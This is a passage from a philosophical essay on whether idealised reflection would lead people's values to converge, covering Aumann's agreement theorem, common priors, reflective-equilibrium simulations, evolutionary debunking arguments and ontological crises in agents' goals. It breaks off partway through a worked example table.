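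Working out what to say in each message is much harder. Aaronson found a way for reasoners with limited computing power to imitate perfect Bayesians, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even in an easy case that needs only 64 messages, that quantity is 262,144. People who thought much faster might find better methods, and Aaronson expects improvements. Still, his results suggest that lasting disagreement is not mainly due to too little time to talk.

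Real arguments look nothing like these exchanges. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Ana thinks the chance is 90%. If they were Bayesians with a common prior, Ana should expect Ben's estimate to average 90% once he heard hers. Hardly anyone enters an argument expecting this. But a stubborn argument does not by itself show that someone is irrational. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite series of announcements could begin a rational exchange. Two people could agree on 1/4 for several turns and then suddenly agree on 3/4. The only exception is a series in which one person claims complete certainty and the other does not accept it at once. Very long standoffs are possible, but Aaronson's limit implies that both people would have thought them unlikely beforehand.

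### Where utility comes in

None of these results involves what people want. To decide what to do, a person needs credences and also utilities, which are numbers for how strongly they prefer each outcome. Suppose a town is considering a plan to restore a wetland. The plan would lower Ana's and Ben's utility by 4 units each, whether or not it works. If it works, the birds will return, which would add 10 units for Ana and 2 for Ben.

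Both begin with a credence of 0.2 that the plan will work. Ana's expected utility is 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2, and Ben's is 0.2 × 2 − 4 = −3.6, so both oppose the plan. They then read the same engineering studies, and both raise their credence to 0.9. Ana's expected utility is now 0.9 × 10 − 4 = +5, and Ben's is 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2, so Ana favours the plan and Ben still opposes it. The shared evidence has created a disagreement about what to do, even though their credences were the same before and after they read it.

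Ana favours the plan whenever her credence is above 0.4. Ben would oppose it even if he were certain that it would work. If he gained 5 instead of 2, he would favour it above 0.8, and the two would disagree only when their shared credence was between 0.4 and 0.8. More knowledge could then make them disagree at first and agree later. Both would oppose the plan at a credence of 0.2, which is a reason not to treat people's present agreement as good evidence that they share values.

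In the reverse case, the birds' return is worth 10 to both Ana and Ben, but Ana's credence that the plan will work is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.2. Ana expects +5 and supports the plan, while Ben expects −2 and opposes it. A trial on a small site then brings both credences to 0.7, so both expect +3 and the dispute ends. The two parents who disagreed about a vaccine had this kind of dispute. An onlooker who knew only that Ana supported the plan and Ben opposed it could not tell whether they differed in their values or in their credences.

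Some mathematicians have extended Aumann's theorem from beliefs to decisions, but the extension assumes the similarity that an argument for shared values would have to establish. Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence Lecture 7*, presents it as a result about "like-minded" people and illustrates it with two detectives from the same police academy. Alice knows everything Bob knows and more, and Bob learns what she has decided. Since they use the same method, he knows that he would have made the same decision if he had her evidence, so he adopts it. Ana and Ben make different decisions about the wetland with identical evidence, so they are not like-minded in this sense and the result does not apply to them.

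Different utilities can also prevent people from agreeing about the facts. If Ben believes the plan has a 90% chance of working but wants to stop it, he has an incentive to announce 20%, since Ana would oppose the plan if she believed him. Once she realises this, she has less reason to trust his announcements, and without trust their credences may never become common knowledge.

### When even beliefs stay apart

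Aumann's theorem also assumes a common prior, which people may not have. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann admits that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. But he does not consider this conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic bias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, the main argument for common priors is that only different information should lead to different credences, and a critic can reply that this merely restates Harsanyi's view.

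Aaronson gives a better argument, which he takes partly from the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as their friends or their kindergarten teachers. They had the same prior before that influence began, so the apparent difference in priors is a difference in experience. If we trace the causes back to conception, the only difference left is in their genes. But if someone knows they would hold the opposite opinion with different genes, they have little reason to trust their own.

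This argument is strong for beliefs such as whether there is life on other planets, because a person's genes have no connection with the answer. It is much weaker for wants. Ana may accept that with different genes she would not care about birds, but this does not show that she is mistaken to care about them. She could correct all her beliefs in this way and still want the wetland as much as before, without contradicting herself.

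Different priors may matter less if people go on learning. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians with different priors who watch the same endless stream of evidence will almost certainly come to make nearly the same predictions about what they will see next. The proof assumes that neither gives zero credence to anything the other thinks possible, because no evidence can raise a credence of exactly zero.

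People can agree about what they will observe and still disagree about what explains it. Suppose that 60% of a very long series of studies of a drug are favourable. Ana thinks this figure is nine times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. Ben suspects that companies hide their failures and that an effective drug would do much better than 60%, so he thinks the figure is nine times as likely if the drug doesn't work. If both started with a credence of 0.5 that the drug works, Ana ends at 0.9 and Ben at 0.1. Another thousand studies will only confirm the 60%. Ana and Ben now make the same prediction about the next study, as Blackwell and Dubins require, but still disagree strongly about whether the drug works.

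In 2016, Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that even very slight doubt about how to interpret evidence can leave people with large disagreements after unlimited learning. Real people may also interpret evidence to suit their politics, but Ana and Ben don't. Each follows the rules of probability perfectly, and thinking faster would only bring them to 0.9 and 0.1 sooner.

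### Are moral claims covered too?

A moral realist has a good reply to the wetland example. If "eating meat is wrong" is true or false, a person can have a credence in it. Aumann's theorem applies to every event people assign credences to, so two ideal reasoners with a common prior could not knowingly disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. Aaronson's version applies to any quantity with upper and lower limits, which could include how wrong eating meat is.

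The reply is valid, but it needs a common prior over moral claims, and it is hard to see where one would come from. Many realists think that basic moral principles, if true, are true in every possible world, as 7 + 5 = 12 is. In Aumann's model, such a principle would be true in every state or in none, so both reasoners would start out certain about it. To let them be unsure, the realist has to add states that differ only in what is right and wrong. The two reasoners must then agree, before they have any evidence, on how much credence to give each of these states.

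For their values to converge, ideal reasoners would also have to agree about what counts as moral evidence. Two people who disagree about eating meat may predict exactly the same observations, including how much animals suffer, so Blackwell and Dubins's result doesn't imply that their moral views will converge. A realist can say that moral intuitions are evidence. But Ana might take her horror at slaughterhouses as a sign that eating meat is wrong, while Ben attributes it to the sentimental books about pigs she read as a child. They would be in the same position as with the drug studies, and no trial could show whose interpretation was better.

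Aaronson also mentions that claims about beauty or morality may be ambiguous. He thinks a common prior would solve this problem, because the two people would give the same probability to every interpretation of the sentence. This would stop them from misunderstanding each other, but they could still want different things. If each person's moral questions are about their own idealised self, as Yudkowsky thinks, Ana and Ben could agree completely about what both idealised selves would want, and each could still pursue their own answer.

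Suppose the realist overcomes these difficulties, and Ana and Ben share a credence of 0.9 that eating meat is wrong. Giving up meat would lower each person's utility by 4 units, while avoiding a real wrong adds 10 units for Ana and 2 for Ben. By the same arithmetic as for the wetland, Ana gives up meat and Ben does not. A realist might answer that a fully rational Ben would care as much as Ana does. Smith's premise that rational desires follow beliefs about what is worth wanting would support this answer, but Aumann's proof does not help establish that premise.

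### Deferring to a survey

People with greatly enhanced minds would come closer to Aumann's ideal than anyone alive today, and they would know that their peers were highly rational too. One suggestion is that they could therefore reach agreement by treating their own moral intuitions as very little evidence and deferring to a regular survey of everyone's moral views. If Ana's intuitions supported a credence of 0.9 in some theory of population ethics and the survey average were 0.3, she would adopt a credence close to 0.3, and so would everyone else. Their intuitions would still differ, but their considered beliefs would agree and their actions might too.

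For a realist, this is sensible in principle, since a million competent judges are likely to know something that one judge does not. But it works only to the extent that the answers are independent. If most respondents absorbed their intuitions from the same culture, the survey counts the same influence many times. People would also have to report what they thought before deferring to the average. If everyone repeated last year's average, this year's survey would contain no new information, and a mistaken average might never be corrected.

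*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* considers a related hope, that people who could each act alone might avoid rash acts by taking one another's estimates into account. It warns that the assumption of identical priors is problematic, and that whatever makes it hard to share data can also make it hard for people to know one another's honest estimates. A moral survey would have the same problem, which would be worse if governments acted on the results, because people who wanted a particular policy would have a reason to exaggerate.

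An anti-realist has less reason to defer. If there is no moral truth for the survey to track, Ana learns from it what other people want, which she may already have known without feeling any need to want it herself. She might still defer to keep the peace, which would make the survey a kind of bargain. And even if Ben were a realist who deferred completely, he could accept the survey's result about meat and still eat meat.

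## Could careful reflection lead people to different values?

Ben eats meat even though he believes he shouldn't, so a critic can at least accuse him of weakness. Philosophers have also imagined people who hold horrible or absurd values without making any mistake. These people know the relevant facts, have consistent aims, and act on them. If such people are possible, facts and logic alone do not determine what a person will want.

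### Coherent eccentrics

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant, argued that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and so must value everyone else's too. In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) replied with the example of a perfectly coherent Caligula, a Roman emperor whose aim in life is to make other people suffer. This Caligula already knows that his victims feel pain, and he enjoys it, so more information would only make him better at torture. To answer Gibbard, Korsgaard's defenders have to show that it is contradictory to value one's own humanity but not other people's.

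In 2009, Sharon Street called such people "ideally coherent eccentrics". Her main example, invented by Parfit, was a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday, though he has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thought the man's preference was irrational in itself. Street defended him, arguing that what people have reason to do depends on the values they start with.

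The example is harder to make coherent than it looks. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, describes one difficulty she raised. If the man's indifference vanishes at midnight, he spends Tuesday regretting the agonising operation he arranged on Monday, which puts his earlier and later selves in conflict. To avoid this, he would have to stay indifferent during the operation, and it is not clear that a pain he doesn't mind at all is still agony.

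Caligula and the alien that cares only about paperclips are a much bigger problem for Smith's original claim than for CEV. But if someone can hold Caligula's values consistently, then two ordinary people can also consistently weigh mercy and desert slightly differently, and reflection need not change either person's mind.

### One person, several idealised selves

There may be no single answer even to what Ana alone would want if she knew everything relevant. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel pointed out that to compare the lives open to her, Ana would have to know what each is like from the inside, which a description might not tell her. She could try living them one after another, but each would affect how she experienced the next. After ten years as a soldier, she could no longer learn what it is like to be a musician who has never seen anyone die. She could forget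 each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but nobody knows how a person would react to remembering thousands of lives at once.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. How a life feels depends on the personality and concerns of the person living it, so it may be impossible to understand all of Ana's possible lives from a single point of view. Someone who could do so might be so unlike Ana that Ana would have no reason to treat their preferences as a guide to her own good.

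Reflection is path dependent if the order of a person's experiences affects what they end up wanting. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but turns most of its readers into egoists. Ana, an altruist, learns that it would change her too. If she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes, but if she doesn't, she will think of it as brainwashing. When a book makes a factual claim, she can check whether its readers end up closer to the truth. On many anti-realist views, she can't check values this way, because whatever her idealised self wants is valuable for her, and there is no further truth to check it against.

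An anti-realist therefore needs some way to choose the right procedure for idealising Ana. Giving her all the facts is an obvious start, but she would still need a way to settle conflicts among her own values. For example, she may have to decide whether to give up a strong intuition for a simpler principle. Scientists can defend a preference for simple theories by pointing out that such theories have often turned out to be true. An anti-realist can't defend simpler moral principles this way, because on their view there is no independent truth about values.

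Another option is to idealise Ana in whatever way she now prefers. But she may have no settled preference, or she may prefer a bad procedure. Some people would choose one that fixed their present opinions forever. It would be circular to reply that they wouldn't choose it if they were more idealised, because the procedure was supposed to define "more idealised". Requiring the idealised Ana to approve of how she was made doesn't help either. A procedure that turned her into someone who wanted only paperclips would pass this test, because she would be glad it had given her the right values.

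More checking doesn't remove the difficulty. Even if ten copies of Ana thought for a thousand years, with another ten approving every step, a hundred copies with a million years might find mistakes the first group missed. There is no natural point at which to stop checking.

A defender of idealisation can accept some vagueness. Perhaps hardly any of Ana's plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Doing so would then be a mistake for her, even if those selves disagreed about much else. In Yudkowsky's terms, Ana's volition would have little spread about bricks and a lot of spread about other things, and the AI in his 2004 scheme would act only where the spread was small. This defence still leaves some disagreement among Ana's own idealised selves, before anyone has compared her with Ben.

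### Why today's agreement may not last

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that people are unlikely to converge even under good conditions. They ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be moved to pursue it. They assume that the best futures are a narrow target, so even a small error about what matters could lose most of the possible value. They also require people to want what is good, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who would keep fighting poverty after learning that something else mattered more would not meet this condition.

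Nearly everyone today values health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Hedonists, who think pleasure is what makes a life go well, want to cure diseases, and so do people who think a life goes well when a person gets what they want. With far more advanced technology, a hedonist might try to create a state of uniform bliss in which people had hardly any preferences left. Someone who cares about satisfying preferences would consider that a poor outcome. The two groups agree now because there are still so many easy improvements that both want.

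Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, while the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Moral progress may have depended on these efforts, and if so, it may not continue for those who cannot make them, such as the 200 million or so chickens that people slaughter each day and people who do not yet exist. Someone could also design digital minds that never complained.

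The authors expect superintelligent advisers to correct many errors of fact and logic, and accept that this could end some moral disputes. But people could choose different advisers, as politicians choose ones who share their outlook, or ask only for advice that fits a religion or ideology they already hold. Some people might also alter their own minds, and people who began with similar values could then become very different.

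Their main argument is a dilemma. Suppose first that moral realism is true. People would then be more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, but the truth might be so far from what they now want that they would not act on it. Some philosophers think believing an act is wrong always brings some motivation to avoid it. If so, people may avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their interests, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think a person can hold a moral belief without any motivation to act on it, in which case people could agree about what is right without doing it.

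If moral realism is false, there is no independent truth to bring people together, and Forethought's essay argues that shared human preferences are too imprecise to do it. Even two people who both wanted only the greatest total happiness would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which brains or machines produce them most efficiently. People with other theories would also need to agree on how to trade happiness against other goods, and on whether each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. People could also reflect in different ways, depending on how much weight they give intuitions, which arguments they count as persuasive, and how far from their present values they are willing to go. Anyone who doubts that there are objective moral truths has much the same reason to doubt that one way of reflecting is objectively correct.

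The paper compares three possibilities: hardly any people with different values would converge; humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs; or a fair share of humans, aliens and AIs would all converge. Many people believe the second, but the paper argues that the other two are more likely. Human nature seems too imprecise to lead everyone to such a specific set of values. Something that could do so, such as very strong arguments or the felt goodness of certain experiences, would probably influence aliens and AIs as well.

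This argument is strongest against the hope that everyone would choose the same best future. It is weaker against CEV, which can act on much less agreement. One part of the dilemma also does not apply to CEV, because the AI would extrapolate people's wishes even if they didn't want to hear the arguments. Indifference to what is right would still be a problem.

### A random walk

The essay's third reason for doubting present agreement is that people have reflected very little so far. Two people who leave the same spot and each walk 10 metres will be at most 20 metres apart, whatever directions they choose. If they walk 100 miles in directions that differ by only 10 degrees, they will end up more than 17 miles apart. The essay suggests picturing moral reflection as at least partly a random walk.

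Suppose Ana and Ben start with identical values, shown as the same point on a map. In each round of reflection, each moves one unit in a random direction. Steps in random directions neither reinforce nor cancel each other on average, so each step adds 1 to the average squared distance between them. After n rounds they have together taken 2n steps, so the typical gap is √(2n), or about 14 after 100 rounds and 141 after 10,000.

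If something also pulls both of them a tenth of the way towards the same point in every round, the gap between them shrinks to 0.9 of its size, and the squared gap to 0.81. The two new steps then add 2 to the squared gap on average. The average squared gap stops changing when it equals 0.81 times itself plus 2, which makes it 2/0.19, or about 10.5. The typical gap is then about 3.2, however long they continue.

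| Rounds of reflection | Typical gap with no pull | With a pull of 1% per round | With a pull of 10% per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Even a weak pull eventually makes a very large difference, but it is almost impossible to detect after ten rounds. So if people have only begun to reflect, how much they disagree now is poor evidence of whether their values will converge. For convergence, the pull must also be towards one shared point. If Ana's and Ben's temperaments drew them towards points 50 units apart, the gap between them would settle at about 50, and a stronger pull would only make it settle sooner.

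The dispute is about whether anything would draw people's values together as they reflect. Moral truth could, if people can recognise it. Shared evolved emotions could too, but they might explain only why people's values start out similar. They would keep drawing values together only if people's emotions stayed similar during reflection, which is less likely if some people redesign their own minds.

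### Simulated reflection

Philosophers have built computer models of one method that might draw people toward the same values. A person using it adjusts general principles and particular judgements until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Suppose someone believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop a riot that would kill five hostages, and that nobody may push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers. They also believe that a bystander may divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker instead of five. The principle that one must not kill one person to save five fits the first two judgements but conflicts with the third. The person can either look for another principle or decide that diverting the trolley is wrong.

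*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) models this process formally. A simulated person starts with some judgements, then alternates between revising a theory and revising the judgements. The model scores each combination on how well the theory accounts for the judgements, how simple the theory is relative to how much it explains, and how close the judgements remain to the original ones. In the trolley example, with one set of weights on these criteria, the simulated person keeps the principle and gives up the judgement about diverting the trolley.

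A larger set of simulations in 2023 tested whether people using this method would agree. It used 13,000 randomly generated networks of arguments among seven sentences, with two random starting positions in each. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached a full equilibrium, and about three-quarters of those had only one possible result. In 2,444 pairs, each starting position led to only one possible equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%), both positions led to the same one.

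Requiring the same equilibrium is a strict test, because people can hold different views that do not contradict each other. Among pairs in which both members reached equilibrium, the share with compatible views rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. But 17% of the pairs that started with compatible views ended with incompatible ones. In a separate test of 30 networks, 870 different starting positions in a typical network led to only 22 equilibria. Yet in every network, each sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in at least one other, so reflection did not settle any single question for everyone.

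The agreement probably came from the reward for simple theories that explain a lot, since pairs agreed more when the programme gave simplicity more weight. That reward pushed every simulated person in the same direction because the modeller gave them all the same weights. If Ana cares more about simple principles and Ben more about his intuitions, it may not push them in the same direction. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, which compares the original model with three variants, also concludes that the right version depends on the context.

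A different model gives less reason to hope for convergence. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten people who think about cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each person's principle consists of a central case and a rule for how similar other cases must be. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, choose a new central case, or change how much similarity the principle requires. Each person is certain to reach an equilibrium eventually.

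When the ten people started with different principles, they usually finished with almost ten different equilibria. Starting with the same principle led to more agreement, but people with more intuitions diverged more, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. They came close to full agreement only when they also considered the cases in the same order, ranked the cases' features the same way, and tended to resolve conflicts the same way.

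Part of this result comes from how Baumgaertner and Lassiter built the model. A simulated person never reconsiders a case after accepting or rejecting it, so an early decision restricts every later one, whereas real people can change their minds. The simulated people also never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation would make their views converge faster. The cases in both models have no real content, so neither model includes the emotions and experiences that humans share. The simulations show that careful reflection does not guarantee agreement, but they don't measure how much real people would disagree.

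### Honour and insult

In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used attitudes to insults in the United States as an example of an actual disagreement that facts might not settle. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had studied these attitudes in the 1990s. White southern men were more likely than northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult, though not of violence in general. In one experiment, an accomplice bumped into male students and called them a rude name. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose much more in the southerners than in the northerners. In another, employers received a letter from a job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight after the man had slept with his fiancée and taunted him about it. Southern employers sent more sympathetic replies than northern ones, but not when the applicant had stolen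 a car instead.

Doris and Plakias considered whether different factual beliefs, irrationality or self-interest could explain such a disagreement. Northerners and southerners seem to agree on what an insult is and how much damage a fight can do. Neither group seems less rational than the other, and the employers had nothing to gain by sympathising with a killer. Doris and Plakias concluded that some of the disagreement would probably remain under ideal conditions, though they did not claim to have proved it.

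A defender of convergence can reply that the case still involves a factual error, and can cite Nisbett and Cohen's own explanation in support. They traced the southern code of honour to herding communities where the law was weak and animals were easy to steal, so a reputation for violence made a man safer. If southerners still think that a man who ignores an insult will soon face something worse, they may want the same things as northerners and disagree only about what happens to people who back down. The southerners' belief may be false in a modern town with a police force.

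To test this reply, researchers could ask people whether a man should still fight if everyone knew that backing down would do him no harm. Those who said yes would value honour for its own sake, even if their ancestors had valued it only as protection. They would resemble the former Catholic who still thinks human life is sacred. The letters to employers do not show whether people value honour in this way, because an employer who sympathised with the applicant may have thought the killing was justified, or wrong but easy to understand.

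### Treating disagreement as normal

Leibo and colleagues think people should plan for disagreements like this to last. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large patchwork quilt. Some people think fairness means equal shares, while others would give more to those who need more, work harder or have higher rank. They can still use the same roads and courts, even if they don't approve of the rules. Someone who loses a lawsuit, for example, may obey the judge out of respect for the process or fear of the police.

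They also doubt that people can tell which of their own values others would share. People learn the rules that every society needs in much the same way as they learn purely local customs, and may face the same disapproval for breaking either. If so, the fact that a value feels obvious to someone is weak evidence that everyone would accept it on reflection.

The authors compare the assumption of convergence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. The comparison is misleading because whether reflection brings people together is a fact about people, which a theorist can't choose. Elsewhere, the authors say that researchers should study the question empirically, and they cite evidence that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. That evidence counts against a strong and rapid pull towards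 agreement. But it comes from people with ordinary minds and lifespans, who may have only begun the process of reflection, and a weak pull would hardly show that early.

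## Could reflection weaken values instead of uniting them?

People who learn where a value came from sometimes lose confidence in it. For example, someone who thinks a certain food is unclean may discover that the rule began as a way of avoiding parasites, and may then see nothing wrong with eating it. If many values are open to discoveries like this, reflection could leave people with fewer or weaker values instead of shared ones. The arguments so far mostly rest on the assumption that people who reflect will still want things.

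### How a debunking argument works

A debunking argument claims that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth. If Ana decided what to believe by tossing a coin, she might happen to be right, but she would have no reason to keep the belief once she remembered how she got it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form roughly as follows:

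1. Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. So the person is not justified in believing the claim.

The conclusion is about whether the person is justified in believing the claim, so the claim may still be true. The conclusion also follows only if the process explains the belief so completely that it leaves no room for good reasons. If Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this does not discredit relativity. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, Marx may later have found good reasons for them.

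Moral intuitions are more vulnerable because people soon run out of reasons for them. Most people who are asked why pain is bad can only say that it obviously is. If evolution would have made this seem obvious whether or not it was true, then its seeming obvious is not evidence that it is true.

Some philosophers use the argument only against particular moral beliefs. In the trolley cases, for example, many people would divert the trolley but would not push a man in front of it. Joshua Greene suggests that humans evolved a strong aversion to hand-to-hand violence because their ancestors lived with it for so long, whereas killing someone with a switch is too recent to provoke the same reaction. In 2005, Peter Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and concluded that such intuitions are poor evidence against utilitarianism.

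The selective argument could also support convergence. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found two conflicting principles equally reasonable. The first is that people should pursue their own good, and the second, universal benevolence, is that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolution gives us a reason to choose the second. They say evolution explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but belief in universal benevolence comes from a general capacity for reasoning. If they are right, reflection would weaken the values that set people against one another and leave intact one that could unite them.

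### Where the debunking stops

Other philosophers apply the argument to every value. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) starts from evolution's enormous influence on what people value. For example, a creature that enjoyed breaking its own bones would have left few descendants. A moral realist could say that natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, but Street thinks this is scientifically implausible. If the realist instead accepts that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, then human values could be correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street concludes that realism is false. Richard Joyce published a similar argument in 2006 and concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified, though he thinks people may have practical reasons to keep using them as a fiction.

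Kahane doubts that anyone can use the selective argument without inviting the global one. Greene finds it uncomfortable to ignore distant starving children merely because evolution left humans insensitive to them. But an egoist could be equally uncomfortable making sacrifices for others merely because evolution left humans sensitive to them. Kahane compares universal benevolence to telling a man who counts the blades of grass in his garden that his garden isn't special, so he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Likewise, if evolution discredits concern for one's relatives, extending that concern to everyone doesn't make it any better justified.

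In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) adds that universal benevolence requires treating everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that it is "empty of content" without a theory of well-being. Yet the belief that pain is bad is among the easiest to explain by evolution, so if an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality towards one's family, it discredits this belief too. The theories of well-being most likely to survive this argument are odd ones, such as the view that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. People who kept only universal benevolence would agree that everyone's good matters equally but would not know what to do for anyone.

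Crisp (2025), in an article also titled *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, still finds utilitarian reasons more stable than egoistic ones, partly because egoism depends on questionable assumptions about what makes someone the same person over time. But he recommends a more sceptical and collaborative method, and more work on moral psychology and on how people could know moral truths.

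### How realists reply

Many realists accept that evolution shaped human values but deny that this discredits them. In 2010, David Enoch argued that if survival is at least somewhat good, many moral beliefs are true, because evolution pushed people towards moral beliefs that helped them survive. Natural selection did this without responding to moral truth itself. Philosophers call this argument a third-factor reply because a third thing, here the goodness of survival, links the beliefs to the truth. Knut Skarsaune makes a similar reply about pain. If pain is bad, evolution led people to a true belief about it. If it isn't, people are badly mistaken, whether or not evolution explains their belief.

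Critics object that Enoch needs to defend his assumption that survival is good, since evolution would produce just that sort of belief. Defenders answer that nobody can show eyesight is reliable without relying on some beliefs that come from perception. The comparison has some force, because philosophers use debunking arguments far beyond ethics. In one that Korman describes, atoms arranged like a tree would cause people to see a tree whether or not the atoms made up a single object, so the experience seems to be no evidence that they do. Someone who still believes in trees despite this argument may wonder why a similar argument should make them stop believing that pain is bad.

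However, the third-factor reply does not save de Lazari-Radek and Singer's hope, because it restores all the values that people found convincing before, along with the disagreements between them. Kahane points out that if some people may rely on their conviction that pain is bad, others may rely on their conviction that parents should favour their own children.

An anti-realist can reply more simply that if values do not have to match an independent truth, they are not undermined by coming from a process that fails to track one. So a person's view of the nature of morality could determine how much a debunking argument changes what they want. If Ana is a realist and Ben is not, they could accept the same evolutionary history and end up with different values.

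### Values that lose their object

A value can also become unclear if the world turns out not to contain the thing it is about. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied this problem in artificial agents, whose goals refer to things in their model of the world. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic, clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as real.

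He proposes translating the goal. He looks for the correspondence between states of the old and new models under which each model best reproduces the other's predictions. Each new state then gets the utility of the old state it corresponds to, or an average if it corresponds to several. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it thinks has four positions, then learns that there are five. The best translation matches the two right-hand ends almost perfectly, so the agent keeps its goal.

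A different goal would have been translated less precisely. In de Blanc's result, the middle position of the new corridor corresponds about equally to each of the two inner positions of the old one. If the agent had assigned a utility of 1 to standing one step from the right-hand end, the new middle position, which its old model did not contain, would get a utility of about 0.5. De Blanc's program also found several different translations that small adjustments could not improve, and he reported the best from ten attempts. Two agents with the same original goal could therefore end up with different goals if they used different translations.

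De Blanc notes that humans face such crises too. Someone who values purity may think certain acts leave an invisible stain on a person. After learning about infection, they may conclude that germs exist but such stains do not. They could then care only about hygiene, attach the feeling to something else, such as sincerity, or drop the value. They cannot learn from biology which of these options preserves what they originally cared about.

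Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. He was thinking of concepts such as cowardice and treachery, which both describe an act and judge it. People in a very traditional society may use such concepts confidently and carefully, and take back a charge of cowardice if they learn that the accused never knew of the danger. Williams thought that these people could know that an act was cowardly. If they start to ask whether their concepts belong to a good way of life, they may stop using some of them. They would then lose the knowledge those concepts expressed, even though they had not found their old judgements to be false.

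Williams's argument is a problem for convergence even if, as a critic can reply, people who give up a bad concept lose nothing worth knowing. Two societies that reflect may each abandon their own detailed concepts and keep only general ones, such as "good" and "right". They would then share more vocabulary, but the general words give much less guidance about what to do.

### Three outcomes for one person

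Suppose Ana values loyalty, purity, fairness, pleasure and love of her family, and reads evolutionary explanations of all five. She learns that disgust protected her ancestors from disease, that people who helped their relatives passed on more of their shared genes, and that groups of loyal members may have beaten groups of disloyal ones.

Ana might keep only a few of her values. She might decide that purity is a relic of disease avoidance and loyalty a relic of tribal conflict, but that fairness and pleasure still matter. If everyone kept the same two, values would converge. This outcome has the weakness Kahane identified, because evolution explains pleasure at least as well as it explains purity. Ana would need another reason for keeping pleasure, and people who cared less about pleasure might not accept that reason.

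Alternatively, she might become less confident in all five. Suppose loyalty has a strength of 8 in her decisions and fairness a strength of 6, and her doubts halve both. Loyalty still outweighs fairness, now by 4 to 3, so she resolves conflicts between them as before. But suppose a shop has given her too much change, and her reluctance to walk back has a strength of 4. She would once have returned the money, because fairness, at 6, outweighed her reluctance. Now fairness is only 3, so she keeps the money. Her reluctance isn't a belief, so no debunking argument weakens it. A general loss of moral confidence could therefore make people act more selfishly without changing their moral priorities.

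Or the explanations might not affect her motivation. Ana may accept that she loves her sister because of natural selection and go on loving her just as much. An anti-realist would say she has made no mistake. Even a realist who thought her belief unjustified might find that her love did not depend on it. In this case, the debunking argument does not make people's values more or less alike.

### Two people with different thresholds

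Erosion could also push people apart. Suppose Ana and Ben start with the same five values at the same strengths, and each rejects a value when the probability that evolution fully explains it and nothing else supports it gets too high. After a first round of reading, both put this probability at 0.9 for pleasure, 0.8 for family love, 0.7 for purity, 0.6 for loyalty and 0.4 for fairness. Ana rejects any value above 0.5, while Ben rejects only those above 0.75. Each later round of reading raises every probability by 0.2, up to 1.

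Suppose each of them has a brother who has cheated in an exam. Fairness (strength 6) counts in favour of reporting him, while loyalty (strength 8) and family love (strength 5) count against it.

| Rounds of reading | Ana keeps | Ben keeps | Do they report their brothers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All five values | All five values | Neither does |
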